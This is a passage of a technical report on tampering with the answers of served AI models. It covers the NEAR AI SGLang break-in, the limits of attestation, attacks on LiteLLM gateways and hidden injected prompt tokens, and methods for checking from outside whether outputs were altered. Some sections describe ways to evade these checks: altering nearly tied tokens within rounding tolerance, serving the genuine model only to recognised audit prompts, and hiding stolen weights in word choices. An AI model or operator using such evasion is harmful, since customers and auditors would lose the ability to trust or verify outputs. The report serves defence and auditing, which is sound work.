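Error-correcting memory protects both the weights and the cache, and would stop most of the single flips that CacheTrap needs. On cards such as the A6000, it takes up some of the card's memory, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine learning tasks by 3% to 10%, according to figures that Al Nahian and colleagues cite. Three flips in the same group of bits can still escape detection. An operator can avoid the attack by not sharing a GPU with strangers. This doesn't slow the model, but the operator has to pay for the whole card even when it is partly idle.

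## The break-in at NEAR AI's confidential inference service

In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that runs open models for customers. NEAR AI designed its confidential mode to keep requests private even from its own staff. The attacker may have read some of those requests, and NEAR AI has not said whether the attacker changed any answers.

### What the attacker reached

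According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, took control of one inference server and moved from there into other company systems. One of these systems supported Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 Private Chat users, along with the plan and balance for some accounts. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment that ran outside the protected hardware. Two customers' API keys appeared in logs.

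Most of the confirmed thefts came from old systems that were still online. But on 8 November the attacker could also have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the inference server processed them. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or users' uploaded files.

NEAR AI revoked the two API keys and all active sessions, replaced its credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on every inference server. It published its report on 9 November.

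In its report, NEAR AI did not give a CVE number, name the affected SGLang versions or say whether the SGLang project had released a fix, as The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) points out. NEAR AI also did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server on 8 November. They may include users of Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, because Brave runs some Leo chats on NEAR AI's protected machines.

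NEAR AI discusses only whether the attacker could have observed requests, although code running inside the engine could also have rewritten the answers. A customer would have received a rewritten answer over the normal encrypted connection. Rewritten answers are hard to investigate afterwards because a confidential service should not keep copies of requests and answers. NEAR AI says it completed a full forensic review but does not say whether the review looked for altered answers.

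### An admin route without a password

Miller (2026) later gave more detail in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. SGLang has a web address, or route, for updating a model's weights, and it turned the data it received back into running code. Operators are supposed to protect this route with an admin password, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that passes customers' requests to SGLang, should still have kept outsiders from reaching the route, but a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

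As with vLLM's similar route, anyone who could reach this one could probably have changed the model's answers by replacing its weights, even without the code-execution flaw.

Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, whereas NEAR AI mentions only requests exposed on 8 November. If the attacker controlled the server from the 6th, two more days of requests may have been visible. As evidence of the missing password, Miller links to NEAR AI's configuration for GLM-5.3-Flash, the model Brave uses for Leo, but that doesn't prove that the attacked server handled Leo chats.

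It is still uncertain which CVE covers the flaw used in the break-in. In July, CERT/CC described CVE-2026-15976, a code-execution flaw in an SGLang weight-update route. That flaw involves loading a weight file from a model-sharing site, whereas Miller describes data that the attacker sent to the route, so the two flaws may be different.

An outside company, teemoon, had come close to finding the problem. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI and reviews each software image that NEAR AI publishes. According to Miller, its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control routes needed no password, and in September that only the proxy kept the public from reaching those routes. They missed the bug in the proxy and did not notice that one of the routes could run code.

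### How confidential computing works

Normally, whoever controls a server can read everything in its memory. Confidential computing prevents the host, meaning the software and staff that run the physical machine, from doing this. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), with a key that the host never receives. The host can still switch the machine off, but it can read the memory only in encrypted form. An inference service also needs a GPU with a similar mode, because the model's calculations run there.

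A customer still needs to know which software is running inside. As the protected machine starts, it hashes each component before running it, and the hardware combines the result with a running value:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the i-th component, such as the operating system or the configuration file that names the exact version of SGLang. The final value, M, is the measurement. Changing a single byte of any component, or loading the components in a different order, gives a different M.

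The customer's app then sends the machine a random number n and asks for an attestation. The machine has created a pair of encryption keys, and the private one never leaves it. The processor signs

report = M ‖ n ‖ H(public key)

with a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The app verifies the signature, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and compares M with an expected value. Anyone can work out the expected value from the public source code and settings, and NEAR AI publishes both. If everything matches, the app encrypts the customer's request with the public key, so only the protected machine can read it.

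If a NEAR AI employee installs a version of SGLang that secretly rewrites answers, the measurement M changes and the app does not connect. Replaying yesterday's attestation to hide the change fails because it contains the wrong nonce n. An intermediary that substitutes its own public key also fails, because that key does not match the hash in the report.

Answers need the same protection on their way back to the user. Miller describes a weakness in Venice, a company that resells access to such services. The key for encrypting answers travelled outside the encrypted request, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could swap in their own key and read the answers. Unless the protected machine also signed the answers, that person could probably edit them before passing them on. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the weakness.

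#### Why the attestation still matched

M identifies the software that the machine loaded, but it doesn't show whether that software is safe. NEAR AI's intended setup ran the vulnerable version of SGLang without an admin password, so the expected value of M matched a vulnerable system. The attacker then modified a program that was already running, which doesn't change M. A customer who requested an attestation during the break-in would probably have received a valid one.

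Frequent attestation checks don't solve this. *Is private inference real yet?* re-verifies the attestations of NEAR AI and other providers every day. It also describes an app that stops connecting to NEAR AI whenever the measured configuration changes, until a reviewer approves the new one. Such an app would have stayed connected during the break-in and disconnected when NEAR AI installed the fix, because the fix changed the configuration.

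Attestation did also help by tying the running service to a public configuration, which let teemoon's reviewers see the missing password in August. More such reviewers would have benefited the service. Miller knows of no bug bounty that covers this software and only one professional audit of it, a 2025 review of dstack, the framework beneath NEAR AI's system.

#### Attacks by the host

The protection against the host also has limits. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's protected machines. Both expose data, and Mior also lets a malicious host change memory and forge attestations. The host could then alter answers while the customer's app still finds the expected M.

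The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that requires control of the server and a device installed between the processor and its memory. The attacker feeds old encrypted data back to the processor, much as an intruder might restore an old signed value in a feature store. Few outsiders could install such a device in a data centre, but a dishonest hosting company could.

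Some providers don't use the protection they advertise. Phala, another confidential inference provider, also suffered a breach in 2026. Miller reports that the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and he says proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack.

### What would have limited the damage

An admin key would have blocked the route that the attacker used, and setting one takes almost no effort. SGLang 1.0, released on 4 December, requires an admin key for such routes, according to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026). This protects only servers whose operators upgrade, and LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) reports that SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

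A version of SGLang with fewer features would have been a stronger protection. A text chatbot doesn't need SGLang's ability to generate images, video, 3D meshes and robot actions, and it usually doesn't need to replace its weights while running. If NEAR AI had removed the weight-update route from its build, the attacker could not have used it even after getting past the proxy. But SGLang has had more than 150 releases since January 2024, or about four a month, so maintaining a cut-down copy would take regular work.

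Separate credentials would have helped protect the account details and the agents. NEAR AI does not explain how the attacker got beyond the inference server, but it replaced all its administrator credentials, which suggests that the attacker may have obtained some. An inference server does not need a password to the customer accounts. The security company Red Canary recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow only specific actions, so that a thief cannot keep using them. Requests on the inference server would still have been exposed.

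A firewall could also have limited the server's outgoing connections to the few machines it needs to reach. This would have made it harder for an intruder to download tools, reach other systems or send data out. It may not have stopped a careful intruder, who could send the server a request and hide stolen text in the reply. The firewall would also have let altered answers through, because they leave the server as ordinary replies.

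If NEAR AI had replaced every server with a clean copy each day, any code the attacker left in memory would have lasted at most a day, and the attacker would have had to break in again. An attacker with a working exploit can do that within seconds, so daily replacement causes little delay unless staff notice one of the attempts. It also requires spare GPUs, since large models take time to load.

### What intruders did elsewhere

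Attackers have also targeted the software around inference engines. Microsoft (2026) investigated three such break-ins. It describes no altered answers in any of them, but the intruders probably had enough access to change some:

| System | What intruders did | How they could have changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to model providers | Stole API keys, copied the database, mined cryptocurrency and added a login key so they could return | Edit requests or answers as they pass through |
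| RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to use | Added hidden code that copied API keys whenever a customer entered them | Replace the documents the model reads |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | Searched other containers for secrets and mined cryptocurrency | Change a step that prepares a model's input |

The RAGFlow intruders came closest to manipulating outputs because they changed the application's code. They used that access only to copy keys, and suppressed error messages so that the application would keep working if the theft failed. Thieves have a reason to leave a chatbot's answers alone, since sudden odd behavior may lead staff to investigate.

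The LiteLLM intruders removed other attackers' mining programs, presumably to keep the processor for themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported another case of mining on a LiteLLM gateway in July. One commentator in that report called it a familiar kind of cloud intrusion, but more serious because a gateway holds so many credentials and permissions.

#### Gateways with a default key

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key at all. Gateways on private networks, which the figure does not cover, may be better or worse protected.

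The master key gives a caller administrator access to LiteLLM. Administrators can add guardrails, small programs that check requests or answers, and Wiz found a way to use them to run code with full control of the server. Every prompt and answer passes through the gateway, so an intruder could alter them for every model the company uses.

Wiz also found that LiteLLM's interface for connecting models to outside tools accepted any made-up token as a valid login (CVE-2026-59822). Attackers exploited this flaw on Wiz's decoy servers. Depending on the configuration, an intruder may be able to use the connected tools to query databases or change files.

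*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two more flaws that Check Point researchers found. One let any account holder change the gateway's configuration, and the other could redirect its outgoing requests. Check Point warned of stolen keys and full takeover. Redirected requests could also let an attacker answer in place of the real model. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9, but eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends version 1.84.0 or later.

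#### Copied prompts and hidden tokens

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials to AI services, then watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, some stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, probably without touching the model.

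Dragos also found a seller on an inference marketplace who changed the model's input by adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The added text may have been an ordinary system prompt or an attempt to steer the answers, but customers couldn't tell which because nobody had told them about it.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes another incident that year, in which an attacker used a flaw in the company's cloud interface to change customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala says it reversed every change. The attack compromised the machines' integrity, but the attacker may not have been trying to alter a model's answers.

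### Whether anyone would notice altered answers

Most of these intruders wanted credentials, computing power or private data. Output manipulation may be more common than these cases suggest, because theft and cryptocurrency mining are much easier to discover. Mining slows a server down, and using a stolen key leaves a record with the company that issued it.

Let q be the share of break-ins in which attackers change answers, a the chance that someone notices and reports the change, and t the chance that someone reports a break-in for theft or mining. The share of reported break-ins that involve changed answers is then

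qa / (qa + (1 − q)t)

Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers change answers in 10% of break-ins, and that people report 1% of those break-ins but half of the others. Only about one in 450 reported break-ins would then involve changed answers. The few incidents described here therefore can't establish how often attackers change answers.

Even when an operator discovers a break-in, it may not look for altered answers. NEAR AI contacted the people whose account details or agents the attacker had accessed, because it could identify them from the affected systems. It would not have been able to identify people who had received a false answer in the same way. Dragos could recognise stolen prompts because it had planted secrets in them. A tester could check for altered answers in a similar way, by sending the service questions whose correct output the tester already knows.

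## Checking from outside whether served outputs were altered

A tester rarely knows a chatbot's exact output in advance, because two servers running the same model can answer the same question differently even when no one has tampered with them. An outside check has to distinguish tampering from this ordinary variation.

### Why identical requests give different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the engine picks each token, and at zero it always takes the highest-scoring one. Answers can still differ at zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one engine answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

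The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums into parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip, the software, the number of GPUs and the other customers' requests in the same batch. A busy server can therefore compute slightly different scores from an idle one for the same input.

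The highest-scoring token usually stays the same. But when two tokens nearly tie, a tiny error can reverse their order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the rest of the text can then diverge.

Engineers can reduce the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated it. Special software can also make results independent of the batch. An auditor with the same chip and software could then demand an exact match. Providers use many chips and programs, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that most checks will still need a tolerance.

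### Comparing samples from the service and a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoided the problem by comparing collections of answers instead of single ones. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes

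D = (average count within the trusted answers) + (average count within the service's answers) − 2 × (average count across the two)

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. To judge whether D is suspiciously large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recompute D each time, and compare the original value with the results. With the usual threshold, an honest service fails this test at most about 5% of the time.

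The auditor can run the test without the provider's cooperation. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected compressed (quantized) or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after the model had trained on 1,000 examples for one pass. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1.

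A flag shows that the outputs differ, not that anyone attacked the service. And an intruder who changes few answers will probably escape. If the intruder replaces a randomly chosen fraction f of the answers, the expected value of D is

D(f) = f² × D(1)

because D is a squared distance. Altering 1% of answers produces only a ten-thousandth of the signal from altering all of them.

Later tests need fewer output tokens or cover other kinds of output, but they still look for a general difference between models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools a model calls, because instructions a provider adds can change the model's text enough for text-based tests to wrongly indicate that the provider swapped the model. Its test detected every substitution in 630 pairs of models, with a 7% false-positive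 rate when a provider had added instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that passing it doesn't prove the service is faithful.

### Fingerprints of internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and they reveal more than the finished text. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) fingerprint the activations of the last layer, which has 4,096 of them per token in Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding mostly disturbs the small ones, so the method keeps only the 128 largest:

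1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial, a formula that returns the right value at each recorded position. This takes 258 bytes, whereas the full activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest activations there.
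4. It compares each pair of values. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the others differ too much on average.

The verifier needs the weights, the prompt and the provider's fingerprints. It runs faster than the provider did because the answer already exists, so the GPU can process all of its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check untrusted machines, describes verification as up to 100 times faster than generation.

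Ong and colleagues tested a fingerprinting method for detecting altered outputs, and it made no errors in these tests. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches, compared with at least 67 when the researchers secretly added an instruction to praise tacos and at least 125 when they swapped the model. Recording a fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token. Ong and colleagues warn that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit arithmetic differs from 16-bit by only a narrow margin.

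TOPLOC has a more serious gap in detecting output manipulation, because it doesn't check how the engine chose the tokens. The intruder in the earlier example adds 5 to the score of "yes" when a customer asks for a refund. The engine continues from "yes" and computes genuine activations for the altered answer, so the fingerprints match. An intruder who rewrites the text afterwards can run the new version through the model and send the resulting fingerprints instead.

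### Recomputing each choice

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, closes this gap by checking the choice itself. An engine's randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the same seed can reproduce it. vLLM adds noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to the score zᵢ of each possible token and picks the highest total:

token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T gᵢ

The verifier runs the finished answer through its trusted copy, adds the same noise and finds the token it would have picked at each position. It then measures how far the provider's token fell short:

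δ = (z + T g for the verifier's token) − (z + T g for the provider's token)

If the token the customer received matches the one the engine should have produced, δ is zero. Suppose "no" has a score of 4 and noise of 0.3, while "yes" has a score of 2 and noise of 0.5, at temperature 1. The totals are 4.3 and 2.5, so the engine should answer "no". If the customer received "yes", δ is 4.3 − 2.5 = 1.8.

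That is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, about one token in 10,000 had a δ this large, so about 3% of honest 300-token answers would contain one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts. In the honest vLLM runs, the provider and verifier picked the same token 97% to almost 100% of the time. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random batch of tokens from an altered set-up scores worse than a random honest batch, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For weights compressed to 4 bits, accuracy exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

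Hardware noise hid the smallest changes. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed GPU types, the method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when both sides used the same hardware and software.

In one simulated bug, which resembles tampering more closely, the engine ignored the scores for 1% of tokens and chose at random between the top two candidates. Averaging δ did not reveal this on the mixed hardware, but looking only at the largest values of δ separated buggy from honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor looking for an intruder should therefore track extreme values as well as the average, since one altered word among hundreds of normal ones may barely change the average.

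The same paper proposes Activation-DiFR, a method that sends a few random combinations of the activations as a fingerprint. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but it doesn't check token choice either.

Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling method. Customers can use it on open models, and a company with secret weights can use it to check its own servers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public Llama 3.1 8B services at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Two services diverged from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older chat template with a different system prompt. The check can therefore detect a changed template, but it can't show whether the change was malicious.

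#### How much room the noise leaves

Any check that tolerates ordinary rounding differences also lets an intruder swap nearly tied tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) measured how far an intruder could use this tolerance to hide stolen weights in a chatbot's word choices. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper's check cut the information an intruder could extract to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

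That leaves little room for stealing a model. But an intruder may need to change only one token to change a decision. If the tokens for approving and refusing a refund have nearly equal scores, an intruder can choose the result without exceeding the tolerance. If one token scores much higher than the other, the intruder has to change the scores by much more.

More precise arithmetic leaves less room for altering outputs undetected. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recommends using at least 32-bit numbers to verify inference. *TAO* (2025) found that results typically differ between devices by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth per operation, so an attacker would have to coordinate many tiny changes to reverse a clear decision.

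### How many answers to recheck

Rechecking every answer would be expensive for a large service, so auditors usually take a random sample. Suppose an intruder alters a fraction f of answers and an auditor independently rechecks k of them with a perfect test. As with the test questions for Grok, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Answers altered | Chance of detection with 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
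|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | About 3 million |

Checking a thousand answers of 300 tokens each means computing over 300,000 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. Investigating false alarms may cost more. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 1,000 checks at f = 0.001 yield about ten false alarms and, on average, at most one altered answer. Staff would need a stricter second test for the flagged answers, for example one run on the same hardware the provider used.

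*IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that a small sample of requests is enough because a provider that cheats to save money has to cheat on a substantial share of them. This is reasonable for a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it doesn't apply to a fraudster who needs only one loan approved.

### Attackers who choose their victims

The formula assumes that the auditor samples from the answers customers received. If the auditor instead sends test questions from a separate account, and the intruder alters answers for only one customer, f is zero for the auditor and no number of checks will detect the changes.

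An attacker can also recognise the tests. *One Token Is Enough* considers a provider that sends known test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could behave honestly at temperature zero, where outsiders can check most easily, and cheat at other temperatures.

Sampling real conversations after the customer has received the answers avoids both tricks, provided the records are genuine. An intruder who controls the server could log the original "no" but send the customer "yes". The customer's app should therefore keep the prompt, the seed and the answer it received, and submit them to a verifier that runs on separate machines. This exposes private conversations to the verifier, which defeats part of the purpose of a confidential service, but it lets a customer recheck an important answer even if the random sample misses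 it.

### What cryptographic proofs add

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the customer check an answer without having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the stated prompt. Unlike attestation, this doesn't depend on trusting the hardware. An intruder who modified a running engine could not produce a valid proof for an output that breaks the rules the proof checks. The model computes with whole numbers, so an attacker can't exploit rounding.

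As of 2026, such proofs are usable for some purposes with language models, though Karvonen and colleagues still considered them impractical in 2025. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes proofs for models of about 30 billion parameters. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proofs are 106 to 477 mebibytes, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core.

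The provider also has to serve the whole-number version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version's top choice matched the ordinary version's at only 86.3% of positions, although two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights, so Sable suits open models.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve and lists an attacker who tampers with the token stream as one of the threats. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and its proofs take about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

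According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and an optional mode checks a whole reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, but Sable does. FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply, so an intruder could cut "You can have a refund if you return the shoes by Friday" to "You can have a refund".

Proving only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the unchecked parts of each answer's computation may contain false results, just as unchecked answers may when only a sample of answers is checked.

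### Correct answers to false inputs

All these methods test whether the output follows from the input, so they can accept an output based on a false input. In the earlier fraud example, an intruder's false purchase count of zero lowered the probability of fraud from 0.90 to 0.20. An auditor who takes the zero from the store and recomputes the score also gets 0.20, and a cryptographic proof of that score would be valid.

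The same thing can happen with a prompt. TOPLOC caught the instruction to praise tacos because the verifier used the original prompt. If the verifier had copied the prompt from the compromised server, the server and the verifier would both have processed the instruction, and their fingerprints would have matched. The auditor has to get the inputs from a source the intruder can't edit, such as the payment log or the operator's signed prompt.

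A poisoned KV cache is easier to expose because an auditor who recomputes everything from the customer's text doesn't use the poisoned entry. But the auditor might struggle to tell HijackKV from honest reuse of a passage in a new position, which also changes the stored numbers.

AI agents add inputs that the customer never sees. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can invent the result of a tool call, such as a web search, to steer what the agent does next. They write that existing proof systems cover only the model's own computation for a single answer. If the provider invents a record of a shop refunding a purchase, the proof can confirm that the model processed the record correctly, but not that the refund took place.

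## What official guidance asks of operators

The four main texts from governments and standards bodies on protecting AI systems from tampering cover access control, data integrity or logging, but none mentions feature stores or KV caches. Operators therefore have to work out how a duty to protect "data" applies to a purchase count that changes every few minutes, or to the stored keys and values of a prompt.

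### Who has to follow them

Of this guidance, only the EU's AI Act is law. The cybersecurity rule in its *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities".

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The first group originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for the second group.

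Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore start using a loan model in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 15 for years by not significantly changing its design.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers a bank's loan model but probably not its fraud model, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The list doesn't include ordinary customer service chatbots either. EU banks still have to secure the computer systems behind their fraud models and chatbots under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

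The other three texts are voluntary. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, covers operators' duties in the most detail. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even a "shall" binds only companies that choose to follow the standard or agree to it in a contract. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, so following it probably doesn't create a legal presumption that a company meets Article 15.

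*AI Data Security* (2025) is a guide by the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence companies, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators to read the guide.

The fourth text is unfinished. NIST, the US standards institute, is writing "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. It first hoped to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. NIST (2026), an outline from January, moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive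 order now requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page still had only a concept paper and the January outline. Organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

| Text | Status | Who has to follow it | Parts of a running system it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guide | Published May 2025 | Nobody | Stored and transmitted data, API endpoints |
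| NIST overlays | Outline only, as of 20 October 2026 | Nobody | Inference services, data pipelines, containers |
| ETSI standard | Adopted December 2025 | Companies that choose it or agree to it by contract | APIs, processing pipelines, system prompts |
| Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Inputs and outputs only |

### What they say about live data and serving software

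The NSA guide covers data used to train and operate AI, but most of its detail concerns training. It recommends digital signatures for datasets used in training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. Fetching a feature value for a prediction doesn't change the parameters, so a bank could follow this advice and still leave feature values, such as purchase counts, unsigned.

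The guide also tells operators to verify a database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. It gives no equivalent rule for predictions. A bank that wanted one could have the model service check each value and, if a check fails, send the payment to a fallback model or a staff member.

Some of the guide's general practices apply to live data. It recommends hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit, and "zero trust" systems, which check every request even when it comes from inside the company's network. It also recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. The payment log can work this way, but an online store can't, because each new count replaces the last one.

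The guide's advice on recognising an attack is less useful here. NSA suggests that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, meaning a natural shift in the input data, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. If an intruder changes one card's count from six to zero, the change is abrupt for that card but invisible in an average over millions of cards. The guide also counts a data source switching from miles to kilometres as drift, although that change would look abrupt and dramatic.

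Of the four texts, only NIST's outline mentions inference services. It asks organisations to consider giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs their own identities, and to restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. This closely matches the separation of readers and writers that a feature store needs.

According to the outline, minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so it extends the analysis of proposed changes to software libraries, containers and data pipelines. A related control is to keep a baseline, a record of the approved configuration, but the outline assigns it only to training and maintenance, not deployment. The omission looks like an oversight, because a missing admin password on a live server is a configuration fault.

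NIST's method may leave a larger gap. NIST starts from a list of known attacks on machine learning, looks for controls that counter them, and assumes that the organisation already has ordinary security controls. Stolen database passwords fall under those ordinary controls, so the finished overlay may barely cover them, even though using one is among the easiest ways to change a purchase count. The January outline refers to the 2025 edition of the attack list, but on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on AI agents.

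ETSI assigns duties by role. The team running a feature store fits its description of a "data custodian", who controls the permissions and integrity of data that an AI system needs to function. Custodians, developers and operators must all keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. For Feast, a complete inventory would include any direct connection to the online store's database, which bypasses Feast's permission checks. However, ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, so a team that relies on the standard's examples of attacks could overlook false values in the online store.

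Article 15 sets a goal but names no particular controls, such as access rules or logs. Its examples of AI-specific attacks include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The last of these could cover a fraudster who shapes payments to get a low score. Only the broader rule against exploiting vulnerabilities might cover an intruder who overwrites the count. That rule concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear whether it covers an employee, like the one who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025.

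### Evidence for a bank's fraud model

An auditor can test whether a bank follows NIST's advice on identities. The bank first lists every identity that can write card counts, which should include the streaming job and very little else. Staff then use the model service's credentials to try to write a count to a test copy that has the same permissions as the live store. A logged rejection is better evidence than a written policy, because Feast leaves a resource open to everyone when no permission matches it.

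Cloud providers' documentation explains how to set such a permission, though none of the official texts does. In Amazon SageMaker Feature Store, PutRecord is the action for writing a record and GetRecord the action for reading one. An administrator can allow the streaming job to use PutRecord and the model service to use GetRecord, each on the card-count group alone. The auditor can read both rules in the exported access policy. If the bank has turned on logging of individual calls, the auditor can also check which identities used each action.

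The ETSI standard requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends analysing the logs. A useful analysis would compare two independent records. If the streaming job reports 4,120,000 writes in a day and the database records 4,120,003, the bank has to explain the extra three, which could be harmless retries or an intruder's edits. The comparison would miss an intruder who had taken over the streaming job, because the job would report the false writes as its own.

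The auditor can also pick a payment from last month and ask which feature values and model version were used to score it, and which job last wrote each value and when. The bank would need the same records after an attack.

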